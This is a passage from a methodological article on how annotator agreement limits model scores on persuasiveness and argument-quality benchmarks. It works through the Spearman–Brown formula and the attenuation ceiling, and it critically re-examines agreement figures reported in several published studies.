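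- The model could answer with some randomness, as the annotators did, instead of always giving the likelier label.

The researchers ran 400 simulations of each of the 54 combinations. The model's average F1 fell below the annotators' in only 8 combinations. In all 8, the researchers had withheld the second feature from the model, and in 7 they had also added randomness to its answers. In the remaining case, the annotators were highly consistent, had identical standards and gave the hidden feature its greatest weight, so they could agree about something the model could not detect. The equivalent in a persuasiveness task would be a model that cannot recognise irony but is trained on the answers of annotators who all recognise it.

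Differences between annotators helped the model. When one annotator was lenient and the other strict, the model learned a standard halfway between theirs, which was closer to each annotator's standard than the two annotators' standards were to each other.

The 46 successes out of 54 are weak evidence of how often real models exceed agreement, because the researchers chose the weight of the hidden feature so that both outcomes would occur, and the simulated items had at most two features. The experiment does show that exceeding agreement depends on whether the model has access to most of what people respond to. Early language software rarely had that access, but it is much more common now.

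Model scores still tend to be higher when annotators agree more. In the first experiment, the F1 between the annotators correlated with the model's F1 at 0.48 across the repetitions. Low agreement is therefore a reason to expect a lower score, though it does not set the maximum.

The mistaken ceiling has had practical consequences. Richie and colleagues give the example of WordSim-353, a collection of 353 word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning. When language models matched the agreement between its raters, other researchers concluded that the collection could no longer measure progress and paid for a new one, SimLex-999. But the scores in WordSim-353 are averages of 13 people's ratings, so their ceiling is much higher than the agreement between two raters suggests.

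### The ceiling for averaged scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the relevant limit in 1904. He assumed that every measurement combines a stable part with a random error. For an argument's persuasiveness score, the stable part can be the average rating that all possible annotators would give. It doesn't have to be a fact about the argument that everyone should accept. The error is the difference between that average and the score from the few annotators who took part.

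The reliability of the scores, R, is the share of their variance that comes from the stable part. The simplest intraclass correlation measures this share.

If a second panel of the same size rates the same arguments, R is also the correlation to expect between the two panels' scores. Each panel's error multiplies the correlation by √R, and √R × √R = R. A perfect model, which predicts the stable part exactly, has no error of its own. Its correlation with the first panel's scores is therefore reduced only once:

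highest expected correlation = √R

Spearman called this weakening of correlations "attenuation." If two panels' scores correlate at 0.64, the highest correlation a model can reach with one panel's scores is 0.80. A model that reached 0.75 would agree with that panel better than the second panel does, and could still improve.

To raise the ceiling, researchers can ask more people about each argument. Averaging the answers of k annotators divides the variance of the error by k. If R₁ is the reliability of one annotator's answers, the reliability of the average is

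Rₖ = kR₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. It can be applied to the evenly split yes/no answers of Ruth and Omar, whose kappa was 0.16. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the reliability of one person's answers is also about 0.16. If more annotators like them labelled every argument, the formulas would give:

| Annotators per argument | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for a model's correlation |
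|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A coefficient of 0.16 counts as "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, yet a model could reach a correlation of 0.81 with averages from ten such annotators. Only adding annotators per argument raises this limit. Adding arguments makes the estimate of a model's correlation more precise, but *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that errors of observation lower a correlation by an amount that more observations do not remove.

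Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the Spearman–Brown formula by collecting ratings for WordSim-353 twice more, with 13 per word pair each time. They averaged k ratings per pair in each collection and measured the agreement between the two sets of averages with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha rose from 0.574 for single ratings to 0.940 for averages of 13. Given only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted alpha across the range of k. In the original collection, reliability was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of 13, which limits a model's score to about 0.97.

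A dataset with several ratings per item contains enough information to estimate the ceiling directly. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a method that works even if some items have more ratings than others or divide people more. For each item, it takes the variance of the ratings and divides it by the number of ratings, which estimates the error variance of that item's average. Then

ceiling = √(1 − mean error variance of the averages ÷ variance of the averages across items)

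Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with three ratings each. To check the method, he repeatedly split the raters in each of four datasets of speech, films and music into two groups. He then used one group's ratings to predict the correlation between the two groups' averages. This correlation should equal the square of the ceiling. The predictions were nearly exact for three datasets (for example, a predicted 0.798 and an actual 0.801) but too low for the fourth (a predicted 0.258 and an actual 0.297).

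The ceiling can also help explain why a model does badly on part of a dataset. Cumlin examined a program that predicts how people rate the sound quality of speech recordings. Its correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.87 overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. For clean recordings, the correlation fell to 0.62 and the ceiling to 0.82, so the labels account for some of the drop. A persuasiveness model tested only on well-written arguments may be affected in the same way, because the stable scores of such arguments differ less.

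Random error also limits how close a model's predictions can be to the average ratings. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, show that the expected squared difference between predictions and averages cannot be smaller than the variance of individual votes divided by the number of votes per item. They examined 18 tests in which people rated speech, images or video from 1 to 5. The variance of the votes for one item averaged 0.64. With four votes per item, even predictions that matched the stable scores exactly would have a mean squared error of 0.16, or a typical error of 0.4 points.

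Some researchers estimate the ceiling by correlating single annotators' answers with the average of everyone's answers. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) does this and warns that a model may exceed the result because it is only an estimate. A model may also exceed it because a good model's predictions can be less noisy than a single annotator's answers. With ten annotators and a single-person reliability of 0.16, this method would give about 0.49, far below the true ceiling of 0.81.

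### What the formulas assume

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that each new annotator is as reliable as those already on the panel and agrees with them equally well. Adding ten careless annotators to three careful ones will improve the average by less than the formula predicts and could make it worse. The formula also applies only to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. The ceiling for majority votes is still easy to calculate, as in the counterexample, if one knows what share of people prefer each argument.

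Both formulas require the errors of different annotators to be independent. Brown disputed this assumption in 1910. *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* (Traub, 1997) reports that he argued measurement errors are not truly random, and later published results that he thought proved it. Spearman replied that if errors were linked, for example because someone took two tests while ill, the remedy was a better experiment.

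In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, three experts rated each summary and then rated it again after seeing one another's scores. If the experts moved towards their colleagues' scores, a calculation that treats their ratings as independent will overestimate the limit on a model's score.

The square-root limit also assumes that the model's predictions are unrelated to the annotators' errors. This assumption is reasonable if the model learned from other people's judgements and has never seen the test labels. It fails if the model has information about the test annotators.

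A ceiling applies only to the population that supplied the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports SummEval ceilings of 0.85 to 0.98 for the average of three experts' ratings and about 0.91 for the average of five online workers' ratings of the same summaries. One language model's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' averages but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the workers'. The experts' averages predicted the workers' averages equally poorly. Both sets of averages were reliable, but they can't both be valid measures of the same quality.

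### When a score is above the correct ceiling

Spearman's result can be rearranged to estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of each measure's reliability. Traub recounts that the statistician Karl Pearson dismissed the formula as "clearly wrong" because it sometimes gave correlations above 1. Spearman answered that chance variation in a sample could produce such values, and recommended setting them to 1. Schumacker gives the same advice in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*. For a benchmark, however, setting the value to 1 may hide a useful warning, because a corrected correlation above 1 means the model has exceeded its ceiling.

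When a model scores above the ceiling, the first explanation to rule out is chance. If the ceiling is 0.60 and the test has 100 arguments, a perfect model will score 0.70 or more about one time in twenty. The ceiling is also an estimate, so a small excess means little without confidence intervals for both the score and the ceiling.

A score far above the limit set by annotator agreement suggests that the model has information it should not have. The test labels may have leaked into its training data, which can easily happen when a language model is trained on web pages that include published datasets. Or the model may have learned the habits of particular annotators. Suppose the same three people label both the training and the test arguments, and two of them dislike rhetorical questions much more than most people do. A model can learn to mark down rhetorical questions and match this panel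 more than 78 per cent of the time, even if the wider population splits 70 to 30 over every pair. The panel's dislike is predictable, so the model can use it to raise its score, even though it is an error for anyone trying to measure what the population finds persuasive.

New labels can distinguish between these explanations. If the model memorised leaked labels, it will lose its advantage on new arguments, even if the same three people judge them. If it learned the panel's tastes, it will keep its advantage on new arguments that the panel judges but lose it when other people judge them. If the advantage remains with both new arguments and new annotators, the estimated ceiling was probably too low.

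Researchers also need to check that the supposed ceiling actually limits scores. In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, Foley (2018) examined 343 web pages that people had rated for how controversial their topics were. He simulated a human competitor by drawing one of each page's labels at random and comparing it with the average label. The simulated person's median AUC, the probability that a controversial page gets a higher score than an uncontroversial one, was 0.89. It fell to 0.85 when he replaced the average with a second randomly drawn label. The best published program had reached 0.856, and Foley concluded that nobody should believe a higher score on this dataset without more labels.

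Foley is right that a program can appear to improve by fitting noise in a small dataset. But his simulated competitor gives one person's noisy answer, and a program that accurately predicted the average label would beat it without fitting any noise. A score of 0.92 on those pages would be worth checking with new labels, but it could well be genuine.

### Whether such a model is better than people

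A model that matches people more often than they match one another has not necessarily judged the arguments better. In the counterexample, the 30 per cent who prefer argument B made no mistake, because they were asked which argument convinced them. The model scored 70 per cent by predicting the popular answer, which was a different task. A person who tried to predict the popular answer could also have scored 70 per cent.

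The winning model may be simple. If 70 per cent of people choose the longer argument in every pair, a rule that picks the one with more words will score 70 per cent, while a person who reads both arguments carefully will score 58 per cent.

Two comparisons would be fairer. Researchers could ask people to predict what most others will prefer, as IBM's annotators had to do when they chose between arguments, and then compare their predictions with the model's. They could also compare the model with a group. In the counterexample, the majority view of three people matches a fourth person's answer 61 per cent of the time, so a model that also scores 61 per cent predicts one more person's answer as well as a panel of three does.

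"Better than people" has a clearer meaning when each item has a correct answer, even an unknown one. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive two bounds for that case. The first is a maximum for the average annotator's accuracy. Two annotators always agree when both are right. If one annotator's being right makes it no less likely that the other is right, both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. It follows that

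average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators)

Strictly speaking, the average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. Xu and colleagues usually leave this out, which gives a tighter estimate that becomes exact as the number of annotators grows. If many annotators agree 58 per cent of the time on average, the average annotator can be right at most 76 per cent of the time.

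The second bound is a minimum for the model's accuracy, equal to its agreement with the majority label. This bound holds if, on items where the majority is wrong, the model gives the correct answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. If the model's minimum is above the annotators' maximum, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

Xu and colleagues applied the bounds to two well-known language tasks. In one, annotators and models judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators' estimated maximum was 87.9 per cent and the best model's minimum was 91.9 per cent. In the other, they judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and the figures were 93.9 and 97.1 per cent. After allowing for the limited number of test items, the researchers were over 99.9 per cent confident of the first result but only 62 per cent confident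 of the second. When the sentiment task had five grades instead of two, no model passed the test.

Those confidence figures assume that the conditions hold. The researchers checked this on two tasks, in which people named the most common colour or shape in a picture, and the conditions held on the 100 pictures used for each. But the models in that check counted objects, so they had little reason to make the same mistakes as people. A language model trained on people's answers may well share their mistakes. If annotators and model both mistake a confident tone for sound reasoning, they will be wrong about the same arguments, and the model's agreement with the majority will overstate its accuracy. Xu and colleagues advise collecting a small set of labels known to be correct and testing the conditions on it before using the bounds.

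The question "Which argument convinced you?" has no correct answer independent of the annotators' opinions. Researchers can define the correct answer as the one most people would give, but then the average annotator's "accuracy" is only the share of people who hold the majority view. Bounds based on annotator agreement are more useful for questions that do have an independent answer, such as which of two arguments changed more readers' minds in an experiment.

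## How much annotators agree in published studies

Published coefficients for agreement on persuasiveness and argument quality range from about zero to 0.61. The studies used different questions, annotators and material. Some report agreement among all annotators, while others report only that of the pair who agreed most.

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi et al., 2017) introduced the Dagstuhl-15512 corpus, which several later studies reuse. Three of the researchers scored 320 posts from an online debate site as low, medium or high on 15 dimensions, including cogency, emotional appeal and overall quality. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen et al., 2024), students scored the same posts. In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher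 et al., 2020), linguists tried out a shorter version of the task on debate posts, answers to online questions and restaurant reviews.

Three other studies asked about persuasion more directly. Pauli and colleagues built Persuasive-Pairs by asking which of two texts used more persuasive language. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) asked people which of two arguments for the same side they found more convincing. *PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) asked viewers how strongly an image moved them to follow advice such as "Do not smoke".

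| Labels | Task | Annotators per item | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl, experts | Score 15 dimensions from 1 to 3 | 3 researchers | Alpha, most agreeing pair | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Dagstuhl, experts | The same | 3 researchers | Alpha, all three | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Dagstuhl, students | The same, in simpler words | 3 students | Alpha, all three | 0.27 to 0.43 |
| Linguists' pilots | Score 4 dimensions from 1 to 5 | Linguists from a group of 4 | Alpha | 0.16 to 0.41 |
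| Persuasive-Pairs | Choose the text with more persuasive language, and say by how much | 3 humanities graduates | Alpha | 0.61 |
| Emotion study | Choose the more convincing argument, or call it a tie | 5 students and online workers | Alpha, most agreeing pair | 0.36 to 0.61 |
| PVP images | Rate the urge to act from 0 to 10 | 4 Korean adults | Fleiss's kappa | −0.03 |

### Which annotators the figure includes

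Two papers report different agreement figures for the same three experts who annotated the Dagstuhl corpus. Wachsmuth and colleagues, who published first, reported alpha for only the two experts who agreed most on each dimension, and their highest value was 0.51, for overall quality. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues included all three experts and reported lower values on every dimension, the highest being 0.45, for reasonableness. With the third expert included, alpha falls from 0.51 to 0.44 for overall quality and from 0.36 to 0.17 for appropriateness. The underlying scores appear to be the same, because the number of posts on which all three experts agreed matches in the two papers (134 of 304 for overall quality, for example).

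The original paper states that its figures are for the two annotators who agreed most, but later papers do not always repeat this. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth and Werner, 2020) gives 0.26 to 0.51 as the agreement between annotators, without that qualification. Someone who relied on that description to plan a similar project would expect more agreement than the three experts achieved.

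Picking annotators after seeing their answers can greatly change the agreement coefficient. Before scoring the corpus, seven of the researchers tried the task on 20 online comments. Alpha across all seven was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension. For the three who agreed most, it ranged from 0.23 for clarity to 0.60 for credibility.

Chen and Eger also report the most agreeing pair, and they had more pairs to choose from. Five people judged each batch of 20 items, making ten possible pairs. Even if all five had answered at random, the best pair would have had an alpha of roughly 0.24 on average. The five were unanimous on an average of 10.2 per cent of items, and at least three gave the same answer on 77.9 per cent. Even if every item with a majority short of unanimity had split four to one, the most favourable case, two annotators would have agreed only 55 per cent of the time. With three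 possible answers, chance agreement is at least a third, so Fleiss's kappa for all five was at most 0.33, while the best pairs averaged 0.47.

The students' figures for the Dagstuhl posts have a similar problem. Of the 248 posts with enough labels, 163 had more than three, and Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three that gave the highest agreement. This kind of selection can produce agreement even from random answers. If four people answered a yes/no question by tossing coins and a researcher kept the three answers that matched best, those three would be unanimous in 10 of the 16 possible outcomes, and kappa would be 0.50. The effect on the students' figures was probably smaller, because many posts had only three labels and the students had read the posts they scored.

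Pauli and colleagues also chose their annotators by agreement. They collected labels in batches of 90 pairs and replaced annotations if two people's answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.2 or less, or if someone made more than one mistake on the check questions. They redid 15.9 per cent of the annotations. Some check questions stated the answer to give, which catches people who aren't reading. Others were ordinary pairs on which people had agreed in a pilot, so an attentive annotator with unusual taste could fail them. The alpha of 0.61 therefore measures agreement among people who had already shown some agreement. The published figures don't show how much lower it would have been without the replacements.

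### Spotting persuasive language and being persuaded

Persuasive-Pairs and the PVP image study differ in too many ways to show why agreement was so far apart. Pauli and colleagues had humanities graduates compare short English texts, while Kim and colleagues had members of the Korean public rate single images. One plausible explanation, which these two studies can't test, is that readers may agree that a headline is full of rhetorical tricks and still differ over whether it moves them.

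The two statistics also treat close scores differently. Pauli and colleagues calculated alpha on an ordered six-point scale. Kim and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, which ignores order, so a 7 and an 8 count as complete disagreement. They also grouped the scores into three bands (0 to 2, 3 to 6 and 7 to 10), but the average kappa stayed at −0.03.

A second problem, which grouping doesn't solve, is that some people give higher scores than others. Suppose one viewer rates four images 8, 8, 9 and 9, and another rates them 2, 2, 3 and 3. They put the images in the same order, but none of their scores match. Each of the four scores makes up a quarter of all the ratings, so chance agreement is 0.25 and kappa is (0 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or −0.33. Viewers in the PVP study differed somewhat in this way. Those who already followed the advice gave an average score of 5.0, and those who did not gave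 4.3.

The image ratings were partly predictable. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which was not trained on these ratings, predicted individual viewers' scores with a rank correlation of 0.19 when given the advice, the image and a profile of the viewer's values. Some of that correlation may reflect how reasonable people find the advice rather than how well the images work, since average ratings ranged from 1.70 for "Do squats" to 8.19 for slowing down near pedestrians. To find out whether viewers agree about the images, researchers would need to correlate different people's scores for images that accompany the same advice.

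Chen and Eger's study allows a cleaner comparison of two questions, because the same people answered both about the same pairs. Besides convincingness, they judged which argument evoked stronger emotions in them:

| Source of the arguments | Alpha for convincingness | Alpha for emotion |
|---|---|---|
| German arguments about factual claims | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Dagstuhl posts | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| UK debates on family and animal bills | 0.46 | 0.45 |
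| UK debates on war and migration | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| German debates on war and migration | 0.36 | 0.35 |

All of these figures are for the best pairs, so they are too high, but they should be inflated by similar amounts. In four of the five rows, the question hardly mattered, while the source of the arguments mattered a lot. But both questions ask about the reader's own reaction, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when annotators judge the language instead. Testing this would require showing the same pairs to two similar groups and asking one group which text uses more persuasive language and the other which text persuades them.

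### Comparing and rating

Comparing items instead of scoring them should raise agreement when annotators differ mainly in how generously they score. The two viewers in the example above would agree perfectly if they chose between the images. Comparison will not raise agreement between annotators who prefer different images.

The Dagstuhl posts offer the closest test of whether annotators agree more when comparing texts than when rating them, because experts rated the posts and Chen and Eger's annotators compared them. The best pair of experts had an alpha of 0.45 for effectiveness, and the best pairs in the comparison task averaged 0.54. Most of that advantage disappears when all the annotators are included. Fleiss's kappa for the comparisons was at most 0.36, by the calculation used earlier, and alpha for the three experts' ratings was 0.33.

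Even this is a poor test of the two formats. Chen and Eger left out the least effective posts, which probably made the choices harder. They also chose posts that differed in emotional appeal and had GPT-4o rewrite some of them to be more or less emotional. Experts did the ratings, while a student and four online workers did each set of comparisons. Any of these differences could have made comparison look better or worse than it is.

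Ratings and comparisons tend to put arguments in a similar order. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) took 736 pairs of Dagstuhl posts for which online workers had already chosen the more convincing post, and checked whether the experts had rated that post higher. They measured the match with a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair matches and 0 when matches and mismatches balance. It was 0.64 for overall quality and 0.59 for effectiveness, even though the researchers define effectiveness as persuading the audience.

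### Texts that differ a lot or a little

For Persuasive-Pairs, researchers had language models rewrite each of 2,697 short texts, including clickbait, propaganda, election debates and appeals for donations, to sound either more or less persuasive. Annotators then compared each original with its rewrite. Both versions share a topic and a position, so annotators' views on the issue have less influence on their choice.

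Annotators agreed more when the models had toned a text down than when they had made it more persuasive. The question, the sources and the way of recruiting annotators were the same in both cases, so this is the best evidence in these studies that the size of the difference in persuasiveness matters. The researchers had picked texts that were already persuasive, which left the models more room to tone them down than to strengthen them. When the models were told to tone a text down, the majority of annotators almost always picked the original as more persuasive. When the models were told to strengthen it, the majority picked the intended version less often, and for posts from a debate forum they did so no more than chance would predict.

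Length may also have helped annotators, because the models tended to shorten texts when toning them down. But the difference in length had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with the annotators' scores, so annotators weren't simply choosing the longer version.

The images in the PVP study probably differed less from one another. Each viewer rated up to 54 images that all promoted the same advice, and the researchers had already removed images that failed to convey the intended reason for following it. An alpha of 0.61 for original texts and their rewrites therefore does not predict how well people would agree about two finished advertisements for the same cause.

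### Experts, students and online workers

Training alone does not produce high agreement. Ng and colleagues' four annotators had advanced degrees in linguistics, and they studied written guidelines, practised on sample arguments and discussed their answers over 14 pilot rounds. Alpha in the pilots still ranged from 0.16, for the cogency of answers to online questions, to 0.41, for the cogency of restaurant reviews. None of the three kinds of text was consistently easier, since reviews had the highest agreement on cogency but the lowest on effectiveness.

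Whether experts or novices agreed more on the Dagstuhl posts depends on how agreement is calculated. When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues pooled the scores for all 15 dimensions, alpha was 0.40 for the experts and 0.37 for the students, who were the novices. When each dimension was scored separately, the students agreed more on ten dimensions, the experts agreed more on four, and the groups tied on one. The average over the 15 dimensions was 0.36 for the students and 0.30 for the experts.

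Pooling probably favours the experts because they gave some dimensions much lower scores than others. They rated about three quarters of the posts low on global sufficiency (answering likely objections) but very few low on relevance. Two experts who share that pattern will look consistent in the pooled data even if they disagree about which posts are better.

The separate figures don't prove that students are more consistent either, because the researchers selected the students' best-matching labels and gave students simpler definitions. Experts were to consider a premise acceptable if it was worthy of being believed, while the students' definition was that the reasons "could be true", which is easier to apply and perhaps a different test.

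In the second 2017 paper, Wachsmuth and colleagues had 102 online workers score the posts, with ten ratings per post, and compared the workers' averages with the experts'. Alpha between the two sets of averages was above 0.40 for ten of the 15 dimensions. The researchers concluded that the workers did almost as well as the experts, because the experts agreed with one another at similar levels. But averages should agree more closely than single ratings. The three experts' alpha for overall quality was 0.44, from which the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the averages of two such panels would agree at about 0.70. The workers' averages agreed with the experts' at only 0.43. Unless individual workers were extremely inconsistent, they must have valued different things from the experts or used the scale differently.

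Agreement with the experts also depended on which workers took part. When the researchers split the ten ratings into two groups of five, the alpha with experts on cogency was 0.38 for one group and 0.05 for the other.

Ng and colleagues then simplified the task. They cut the 15 scores to four and turned the remaining dimensions into guiding questions, such as whether the justifications were believable. Ten new online workers scored each of 200 Dagstuhl posts, and their averages were closer to the experts' than before:

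| Dimension | Original task | Simplified task |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Effectiveness | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Reasonableness | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The first column comes from the original paper. Ng and colleagues reprint two of its figures incorrectly, as 0.38 for effectiveness and 0.13 for reasonableness. The improvement holds with either set of figures, but the simpler task may not be the only reason for it, because the ratings came from different workers, and the choice of workers had mattered a lot in the original study. A simple task doesn't always help, either. Ng and colleagues point out that IBM's yes/no question about recommending an argument produced an average kappa of only 0.12.

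### From low agreement to "subjective"

Most of these researchers explain low agreement by saying the task is subjective. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, for example, write that the low figures underscore how subjective it is to assess argument quality. But a low coefficient is not enough to show that a task is subjective in the sense that careful people who understand the question would keep giving different answers. Carelessness, an unclear question or very similar arguments can also lower agreement.

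Alpha can be low even when annotators often give the same score. Emotional appeal had the lowest alpha in the original Dagstuhl paper, 0.26, and the researchers took the low figures for rhetorical dimensions as a sign of subjectivity. Yet all three experts gave the same score for emotional appeal on 42.8 per cent of posts, almost as often as for overall quality (44.1 per cent), which had the highest alpha. The majority score for emotional appeal was "medium" on 77 per cent of posts, partly because many posts didn't use emotion. Chance would therefore predict most of the matches, and the few posts that stood out had a large effect on alpha. The experts were unanimous least often on appropriateness, at 17.4 per cent.

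Wachsmuth and Werner trained a program to predict the experts' average scores from features of the text. They found no significant improvement over a constant guess for clarity, credibility or emotional appeal, and suggested that these dimensions may be subjective, citing the low agreement. But so many posts were rated "medium" that the program had little room to improve on a constant guess, which was off by only 0.31 points for emotional appeal, compared with 0.45 for overall quality.

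Wachsmuth and Werner also found that the program learned to predict one of the three experts' scores fairly well and another's hardly at all. The unpredictable expert may have been inconsistent, or may have responded to qualities the program could not detect. They acknowledge that the predictable expert might have been more reliable or more influenced by surface features. Length was among the most useful features for predicting scores, so the experts' agreement may partly reflect a preference for longer posts.

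Individual disagreements are just as hard to interpret. One post argued for banning plastic water bottles because they pollute the land and contain only filtered tap water. The experts scored its effectiveness 3, 1 and 2. The expert who gave it a 1 also scored it a point below both colleagues on several other dimensions. That expert may have disliked this post or may hold all posts to a stricter standard.

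Ng and colleagues' results suggest that taste was not the only cause of disagreement. If it had been, clearer instructions should have made little difference. Their linguists also said the simplified task took less time and mental effort, which suggests that difficulty was part of the problem.

Kim and colleagues describe the disagreement in the PVP study as "pluralism" that follows from people's different values. They suggest that viewers judge images more consistently when the advice is based on safety or shared norms. Their examples are "Do not visit dangerous countries", with a kappa of 0.37, and "Tell ROTC students they look cool" (about trainee military officers), with a kappa of −0.23. But the second-highest kappa, 0.28, was for posting pictures with pets on social media "to look kind", which has little to do with safety. A few examples from either end are weak evidence, because with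 596 pieces of advice and about four viewers for each, some kappas will be high or low by chance.

The PVP researchers collected data that could help separate stable preferences from random errors. Each viewer rated three of the images twice, and the researchers treated a difference of more than two points as a sign of unreliability. The paper uses this check only to screen out bad annotators. It reports that three people failed at least two of its three quality checks, but it does not report how closely viewers' repeated scores matched. The repeated images were also especially good or bad, chosen because people were likely to rate them consistently.

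Knowing how consistent each person is would also help interpret Chen and Eger's main finding. They asked people whether they preferred an emotional argument or a less emotional one, then had GPT-4o change the emotion in one or both and asked again. People's preferences stayed the same in 54 to 62 per cent of cases. In the political debates, changes suggesting that emotion helps were about eight percentage points more common than changes suggesting that it hurts.

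Nobody judged the same unaltered pair twice, so some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency could even produce the difference in direction. A change of mind after the rewrite counts as evidence that emotion helps if the person first preferred the emotional argument, and as evidence that it hurts if they first preferred the other one. People who usually preferred the emotional version at first would therefore appear to respond to emotion even if they changed their minds at random. Repeating some unaltered pairs would show how often people change their minds when nothing has been rewritten.

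## What happens when arguments are labelled again or disputed ones are removed

When individual annotators often disagree, their averaged labels may or may not come out the same a second time. Researchers can test this by collecting the labels again, or by splitting the annotators into two groups and comparing the groups' averages. Many instead remove the items annotators disagreed on. This raises measured agreement, but it also changes what a model's score on the dataset means, because the score no longer covers the disputed items.

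### Labelling the same arguments twice

Toledo and colleagues at IBM asked 15 to 17 online workers to judge each argument and each pair of arguments. After they removed unreliable workers, each argument had 11.4 usable answers on average and each pair had 15.9. They calculated Cohen's kappa for every two workers who had judged at least 50 of the same items, averaged the results for each worker, and then averaged across workers. The resulting average was 0.10 for single arguments and 0.42 for pairs of arguments.

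To test the averages, the researchers took the 1,154 arguments with at least 14 usable answers and split each argument's answers into two equal groups. The shares of yes answers in the two groups had a correlation of 0.53. They also had crowd workers label 500 pairs again a few months later. The share of workers who chose the first argument in each pair had a correlation of 0.81 between the two rounds.

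Gretz and colleagues collected ten answers for each of their 30,497 arguments from a group of 600 workers who had agreed well with others in earlier tasks, but kappa was only 0.12. They also split each argument's ten answers at random into two sets of five, adapting a design from *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which compared two groups of nine. The scores from the two sets correlated at 0.42.

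The Spearman–Brown formula predicts these correlations from kappa. For Gretz and colleagues, it gives 5 × 0.12 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.12), or 0.41.

| Labels | Kappa between two people | People per group | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gretz and colleagues, single arguments | 0.12 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Toledo and colleagues, single arguments | 0.10 | 7 or more | 0.44 | 0.53 |
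| Toledo and colleagues, pairs | 0.42 | about 16 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The prediction for Gretz and colleagues' data was almost exact. Results for Toledo and colleagues' single arguments were somewhat better than predicted, perhaps because some groups had eight answers or because the arguments with the most usable answers were not typical.

Panels of 16 agreed on the pairs less than predicted, and the gap is larger than it looks. Their correlation of 0.81 implies a reliability of about 0.21 for one person, half the reported kappa. The 500 pairs also came from a filtered set in which at least 70 per cent of workers had agreed on each winner, which should have raised the correlation.

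Test questions may explain the difference. At least a fifth of each worker's answers were to test questions, which in the pairs task were pairs with an obvious winner. Workers who missed 30 per cent of them had to leave. If the kappa of 0.42 includes those answers, it overstates agreement on ordinary pairs. The test questions for single arguments asked only which side an argument supported, so they could not have raised the kappa of 0.10 in the same way.

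The agreement scores of 0.42 for pairs and 0.10 for single arguments also don't show that people agree four times as well when they compare arguments. The researchers selected pairs whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2, so most pairs had a likely winner. They also removed workers whose answers about pairs agreed poorly with other people's. For single arguments, they applied that check only to the question about which side the argument supported.

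Toledo and colleagues found another sign that the pairwise choices were consistent. Workers had compared every pair in 892 sets of three arguments, and in 96.2 per cent of these sets their choices fitted a single order. For example, if workers prefer A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. Random choices would fit a single order 75 per cent of the time. But the selection rule made consistent choices easier, because it ensured that the three arguments in each set had individual scores at least 0.2 apart.

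### A ceiling for the 30,497 arguments

Gretz and colleagues' published scores use all ten answers, so they are more reliable than the scores from five. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the correlation of 0.42 gives a reliability of 2 × 0.42 ÷ 1.42, or 0.59. The ceiling for a model's correlation with these scores is therefore √0.59, or about 0.77. Starting from the kappa of 0.12 instead gives a reliability of 0.58 and a ceiling of 0.76.

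The best model in the paper was a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its correlation with the weighted-average scores was 0.52. This is higher than the 0.42 between the two halves of the annotators, but each half had only five answers, while the model was matching an average of ten. The same formulas show how well other people would have predicted the ten-person scores:

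| Predictor | Correlation with the ten-person score |
|---|---|
| Length of the argument | 0.21 (measured) |
| One new worker | 0.27 (calculated) |
| Average of five new workers | 0.50 (calculated) |
| Best model in the paper | 0.52 (measured) |
| Average of ten new workers | 0.59 (calculated) |
| Perfect model | 0.77 (calculated) |

The model predicted the scores about as well as a panel of six people would have, but still fell well short of the ceiling. A single worker's yes or no is so noisy that it predicts the panel's score only slightly better than the argument's length in characters does.

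These calculations are approximate for several reasons:

- The Spearman–Brown formula requires an intraclass correlation, and kappa is a substitute. The two are nearly equal for yes/no answers if annotators say yes about equally often. Wong and Paritosh cite a proof that the intraclass correlation matches one weighted form of kappa.
- The formula applies to plain averages, but the published scores give some workers more weight than others. The researchers had to estimate those weights again from half the data, which probably made the two halves less alike.
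- The kappa covers only workers who shared enough items with others.
- The ceiling describes all 71 topics in the dataset, while the researchers tested the model on 15.

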